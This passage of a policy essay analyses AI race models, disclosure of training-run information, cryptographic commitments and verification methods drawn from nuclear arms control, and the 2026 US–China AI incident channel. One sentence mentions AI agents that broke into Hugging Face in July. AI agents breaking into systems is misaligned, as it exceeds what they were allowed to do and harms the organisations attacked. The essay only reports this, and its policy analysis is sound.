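Suppose there are two teams with capabilities of 1.2 and 1.0, both know these numbers, and e = 1. If the leader chose precautions of 0.5, it would score 0.7. The second team could then choose precautions just under 0.3 and win, with a 30% chance of success instead of the nothing it would get from losing. To prevent this, the leader cuts its precautions to 0.2. The second team could now win only by cutting its own to zero or below, and at zero a disaster is certain, so it has nothing to gain. The leader wins the race with an 80% chance of causing a disaster. In general, up to a maximum of 1:

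leader's precautions = gap in capability / e

A leader that is far ahead can be careful without much risk of losing its lead, but one that knows its rival is close behind cannot. If each team knows only its own capability, a strong team can assume it is probably ahead and take more care.

The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster for two teams. A higher µ means capability matters more in the race and cutting precautions matters less.

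| Enmity and µ | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| e = 1, µ = 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 1.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

Knowing the rival's capability makes disaster more likely when enmity is strong, especially if µ is high, but can make it slightly less likely when enmity is weaker and µ is low.

The model implies that secret reports can raise the danger even if a rival learns nothing from them, because the government receiving them learns more about its own companies. Moving from complete ignorance to knowing one's own capability raises the danger in all three rows. In practice the effect is probably small, because a government with leading AI companies already has a fair idea of its own capability.

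The model also leaves out factors that matter for reassurance. The teams choose once and can't negotiate or respond to each other's later behavior. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust needed for an agreement. Delaying a training run resembles a precaution because it slows the team down, but teams in the model can't stay out of the race.

### When luck affects the result

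In that model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck. They considered two states and added a number, m, for how decisive a lead is:

chance that the leader wins = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

With a lead of 0.2, measured after subtracting precautions, the leader wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6, and 98% if m is 20.

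They found that information has opposite effects. States may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut precautions to win. In their main simulation, with enmity at 0.9, public information was riskier than private information only when m was above about 6. Below that, a state gains too little from cutting precautions to justify the danger, and a weak state that knows it is far behind has less reason to gamble. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which describes a related model, reports that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the one behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

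So the earlier warning about too much information holds when rivals are hostile and a small lead is likely to decide the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect small leads to matter less early in a technology's development, when progress is uncertain, and more near the end. In 2023 they warned against hype about language models and cited experts who thought human-level AI was still decades away, but that view is a much weaker reason for calm in late 2026.

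The dangerous conditions look fairly plausible among the leading American companies. Anthropic's chief executive regards even a six-week delay as substantial, which suggests he thinks small leads matter. But these companies already know they are close, so a report confirming it might not change much. The American lead over China is probably larger, and exact figures could either discourage the Chinese government from racing or show it that catching up is possible.

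### Worst-case estimates

Uncertainty can also drive a race, because cautious planners prepare for more than they expect. In a hypothetical case, American analysts think the largest Chinese training run next year will probably use 10^26 FLOP but can't rule out 10^27. An American planner determined not to fall behind would prepare for 10^27. If the planner then received a report of 3 × 10^26 FLOP and could check it, a smaller American run would seem sufficient, even though the reported figure is three times the analysts' best guess.

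The best-known case is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. By 1961, US officials had learned that the Soviet Union had four, while the United States had 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly disclosing how few missiles it had.

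Perhaps it would have, but the United States did most of its buildup after learning in 1961 that it was ahead, and it had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965. The comparison suggests that news of a rival's weakness is more useful before a government commits to a large program. Similarly, a report that arrived after a company had paid for the chips and electricity for a training run would be less likely to change its plans.

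The Space Race shows the opposite danger. The United States knew about the Soviet satellite program but underestimated it, and President Eisenhower made the American program a priority only after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The first American satellite followed four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases show that both effects can happen but not how often.

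### Which facts to reveal

Information about intentions is probably the safest to reveal, if the rival can believe it. In *Racing to the Precipice*, less enmity lowers the danger whatever the teams know about each other's capabilities. Evidence that a government shares some of its rival's aims, or has decided to hold back, could reduce enmity. This evidence is also the hardest to provide, because a government can't measure intentions the way it can electricity use.

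Information about a team's precautions can give a rival less reason to rush, provided the rival doesn't regard losing as a catastrophe. At e = 0.5, another team's success is worth 0.5 to the rival. If that team's precautions give it a 90% chance of success, letting it win is worth 0.45 on average. At a 30% chance, letting it win is worth only 0.15, so the rival has more reason to rush. At e = 1, letting the other team win is worth nothing however careful it is, and a very hostile rival might see the precautions only as a chance to overtake.

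| What a rival learns | Likely to calm it if | Likely to alarm it if |
|---|---|---|
| The other side's intentions | It can confirm a decision to hold back | The reports seem meant to help the military get better models |
| The other side's precautions | It could live with losing to a careful developer | It sees a chance to overtake |
| The other side's capability | The gap is wide, or its worst-case estimate was too high | The gap is narrow and a small lead could decide the race |

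A wide gap can also make a bargain possible. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the lagging side agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. If the rewards of being first are high, whether such a pact can prevent a race depends on the size of the gap, so both sides would need some idea of that size before they could agree.

California requires companies to publish their precautions but not the size of their training runs. The disclosures therefore don't show a hostile competitor how close it is to those companies, but they also do nothing to correct an exaggerated estimate of what the companies are building.

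## How reports made at home could reach a rival

A government that wanted to reassure a rival could release a few figures from its developers' filings, or let the rival check a filing without reading all of it. It couldn't simply hand over the filings, because they may contain trade secrets and details useful to spies. The options range from publishing a total, which needs no one else's agreement, to allowing foreign inspections, which would probably need a treaty.

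### Published totals

A regulator could publish each year the number of training runs developers reported above the threshold and the total computation those runs used. California will start publishing similar annual figures for safety incidents in 2027. The figures on training runs would be available to everyone, including competing firms that have no diplomats to request them.

A rival would still rely on the reporting government's word. Outsiders could catch a reported total that was much too low by adding up their own estimates for models already on sale, but they couldn't catch one that left out unreleased models.

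A published total can also reveal more than the regulator intends, because very few companies train models this large. If two companies report a combined 9 × 10^26 FLOP, the one that used 4 × 10^26 can subtract its own figure and learn that its competitor used 5 × 10^26. The regulator could publish a range instead, but a foreign government would learn less from it.

### Declarations between governments

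A private declaration can be more detailed because only one government reads it. For example, US officials might tell China that American developers plan three runs above 10^26 FLOP in the next six months, without naming the companies.

A rival would have little reason to believe what officials say about training runs if it had only their word. A domestic reporting duty makes their statements a little more believable, because officials who lied would contradict documents in their own files, which could leak.

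Rival governments already exchange notices like this. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching any long-range ballistic missile, though neither promised to launch fewer. The notices were easy to believe because each side had satellites and radar that would probably detect a launch the other hadn't announced. A training run is much harder to detect from outside, especially in a data center that was already busy.

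The Vienna Document, a set of rules meant to build confidence between armies, requires European governments to give 42 days' notice of exercises with at least 9,000 troops and to invite foreign observers to those with at least 13,000. Russia and Belarus announced 12,700 troops for their Zapad exercise in 2017. Western officials thought the real number was several times higher and suspected Russia of presenting one large exercise as several small ones. A government could similarly report one large training run as several smaller ones, each just below a compute threshold.

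### Matched filings exchanged at the same time

A government that sends a declaration gives away information and may get nothing back. If both governments required their developers to fill in the same form, the governments could swap the completed forms. Under the New START treaty, which took effect in 2011, the United States and Russia agreed to exchange data on their long-range nuclear forces every six months.

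The American and Chinese governments would need to exchange their reporting forms at the same moment. Otherwise, whichever went second could read the other's figures before deciding whether to reply and how honestly. OpenAI took the risk of going first in November, when it published its loss curve 12 days before Anthropic published one. Anthropic did reply, but the two governments have much less reason to trust each other than the two companies do.

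The two governments would also have to agree on what to count. A developer might use 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and another 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. Its model would exceed a threshold of 10^26 only if both stages counted. At present neither government makes its developers report planned runs, so there are no such requirements to match.

### Sealed filings opened later

With a cryptographic commitment, a government could send a rival a filing now and let the rival read it later. This resembles giving the rival a locked box and keeping the key. The rival can't read the filing until it gets the key, and the government can't change the filing in the meantime.

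The "box" is a short string of characters that acts as a file's fingerprint. A program called a hash function computes it from a file of any length, and the string has a fixed length, often 64 characters. Changing one digit in the file produces a very different fingerprint. If the hash function is sound, nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same fingerprint. When the sender reveals the filing, the rival runs the program on it and checks that the fingerprints match.

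Short, predictable filings need extra protection. A figure between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP, rounded to two significant figures, has only about 180 possible values. A rival that knew the layout of the form could try them all and see which one produced the fingerprint. So the sender adds a long random number, which it keeps secret until it opens the filing:

fingerprint = hash(filing + random number)

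Commitments would also solve the problem of who answers first. Each government would send fingerprints of its filings, and neither would open a filing until both sets had arrived. Either could still refuse to open its filings, but the other would notice.

To protect recent secrets, the governments might wait a year and then open only a random sample. For example, American developers submit 20 filings, of which 2 are false, and China chooses 5 at random to open. Both false filings stay sealed only if the first is among the 15 unopened filings and the second is among the other 14:

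chance that at least one false filing is opened = 1 − (15/20 × 14/19) ≈ 45%

The fingerprint shows only that nobody has changed a filing since the sender sealed it. If the filing was false from the start, China would need independent evidence to expose it even after opening it, such as electricity records or an employee's account. The last column of the table assumes that China has a 50% chance of finding such evidence against each false filing it opens.

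| Filings opened, out of 20 | Chance of opening at least one false filing | Chance of exposing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 24% |
| 10 | 76% | 44% |
| 14 | 92% | 58% |
| 20 | 100% | 75% |

Without independent evidence, every figure in the last column would be zero. And if a developer never reported a twenty-first run, China could open all 20 filings without learning about that run.

The delay is also a problem for a rival that must decide this month whether to postpone a run. Sealed filings are more useful for building a record of honesty over several years.

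A more elaborate technique, the zero-knowledge proof, could show immediately that a sealed figure was below an agreed limit without revealing the figure. But it would not show whether the figure the developer entered was true.

### Outside checks

Nuclear inspectors have decades of experience checking what governments report about themselves. Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that most countries must declare the amount and location of all their nuclear material. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then measure the material, check the layout of the sites and keep them under surveillance.

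The IAEA's standard agreement also requires each country to run its own national accounting system. The operator of a power station reports to its government, and the government reports to the IAEA. Domestic reporting of training runs could likewise be the first step in an international declaration.

The record of nuclear verification is encouraging for declared sites. Baker looked at the strongest verification system for each of three kinds of agreement, covering the spread, number and testing of nuclear weapons. None of these systems has had a known major failure, although at most a few known attempts at serious cheating have tested them. An earlier IAEA system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. After Iraq nearly developed a nuclear weapon despite inspections, governments made the system much stronger.

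Even a false declaration can help inspectors by giving them a specific claim to disprove. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, in a single operation. The IAEA's samples pointed to several operations, and American satellite pictures suggested that the country was hiding nuclear waste. Without the declaration, the samples would have been much harder to interpret.

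Baker recommends that governments start with an incomplete AI verification system that they can expand quickly if they later choose. All the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before they inspected long-range ones. A domestic reporting duty would be a reasonable start, because developers would get used to counting their computation and officials would learn what to ask.

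*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods for catching forbidden training runs or data centers, and domestic reporting is not one of them. Five need little or no cooperation from the suspected country: satellite and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three are inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers. The last two depend on chips that reveal their location and chips that send an alert if someone uses them for a forbidden purpose.

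A domestic filing would be most useful during inspections of developers, which include interviews and audits of documents and training records. Inspectors could compare the filing with the developer's records and then with electricity use. Wasil and colleagues warn that energy estimates may catch only large violations, and that a government could hide a data center's power use by putting the data center inside a power station.

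*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that declared uses of AI chips follow the rules, and they must rule out undeclared uses in both known and hidden data centers. Declared uses are those that are self-reported, so a domestic filing could be the starting point for the first task.

They propose six largely independent ways to do the checking, which they call layers:

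| Layer | How it would test a filing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips keep records of what they computed | Unsolved technical problems; some chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices compare data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Inspectors repeat parts of the declared work and check that total chip use adds up | Unsolved technical problems; needs separate computers that both sides trust |
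| Whistleblower programs | Employees report false or missing filings | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between employees' accounts | Employees may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages reveal what the filing omits | Hard to show the evidence to others |

The sensor layer shows why a filing on its own may be too narrow. At the speed in the earlier H100 example, 20,000 chips could perform about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. If the developer reported two runs of 9 × 10^25 FLOP, 1.3 × 10^26 would be unexplained, which is enough for an unreported run above the American threshold. The chips may have spent that time answering customers' questions, but inspectors couldn't tell, because a law that covers only large training runs wouldn't require the developer to report that work.

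To be useful to inspectors, a declaration would have to account for everything a data center did. The cluster reports under Biden's order would have covered less.

Baker and colleagues think governments could start fairly soon on the three layers that rely on people, but they say it is unclear how effective these layers would be. They expect that cheats could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Their plan is for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so it wouldn't cover a specialized biological model that developers could train in hours.

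### When proof exposes a weakness

Inspections can fail for a political reason even if the technology works. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is keeping an agreement, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. Sometimes no amount of monitoring does both, so two states may keep arming even though both would prefer to stop.

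One case is Iraq, which got rid of most of its banned weapons after the 1991 Gulf War but kept obstructing UN inspectors. Saddam Hussein feared that full openness might show Iran how weak Iraq had become and help the United States find him. He had some grounds for the second fear, because American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on his security services.

For AI, the trade-off depends on what the rival asks to see. Satellites can photograph a large commercial data center, so its location is hardly a secret. A developer has much more to lose by revealing its model's design or training methods, but a rival can learn whether a run exceeded a threshold without seeing either. A secret military program may need to hide that a run exists at all, and even a yes-or-no answer would reveal that.

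Baker is more optimistic than Coe and Vaynman, provided researchers can develop secure ways to inspect chips without revealing what the chips are working on. He points out that nearly all countries disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the superpowers even shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases.

The superpowers could risk doing that partly because they also had missiles on submarines at sea, which an attack on the bases would have missed. A country with most of its AI chips in a few data centers has no such reserve, so it might reasonably worry about telling a rival in detail which sites matter most.

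Even close allies can refuse to share. British scientists helped build the first atomic bombs, but in 1946 the US Congress passed a law that cut off most nuclear cooperation with Britain. Full cooperation didn't resume until 1958.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The US and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI accidents. On September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). He left US chip export controls out of the proposal.

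Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. They set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and agreed to create a communication channel for incidents. The White House promised another exchange by November in a fact sheet quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China confirmed the dialogue and the channel in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

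The United States and China have both agreed to the channel, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to use it or what each side would tell the other. By mid-November the governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

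Bessent gave a fuller account in a speech in New York on November 10. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology. He repeated that they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents. His reported remarks included no plan to exchange notices of training runs.

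Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The Chinese account didn't mention the incident channel.

The next day Bessent described a different achievement, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. The agreement limits how armies use finished models, so both countries could comply with it while training ever larger ones. In the same interview Bessent said American AI companies needed to keep their lead.

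### An incident alert is not notice of a training run

A government sends an incident alert after something has gone wrong, while notice of a training run would be due before the run, whether or not anything later went wrong. If the channel had existed in July, American officials might have used it to warn China about the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The warning could have helped China protect its own companies without including how much computation OpenAI had used or what it planned to train next.

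Silence on the channel would also be hard to interpret. If China heard nothing for six months, it couldn't tell whether American developers had had no serious incidents or hadn't reported them. It couldn't conclude that they had stopped training large models either, since a large run can finish without a serious incident.

The channel depends on domestic reporting because a government can't warn a rival about an accident it hasn't heard of. The government also has to decide which accidents are serious enough to warn about. California officials decided the Hugging Face break-in didn't meet their state's threshold for a report. If the United States and China used different thresholds, one might send an alert about an event the other would consider routine.

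Either government could propose adding training runs to the dialogue, but the dispute over chips would make that difficult. On November 16 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. If China declared a large run, American officials could estimate how many advanced chips the run had needed and might use that as evidence for tightening the controls on Chinese companies.

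Agreements to warn of incidents have led to broader notification before. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to warn each other about nuclear accidents and to give notice of certain missile tests in the other's direction. In 1988 they extended the notices to every long-range missile launch. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, but neither government could reliably notify the other of training runs without new reporting rules at home.
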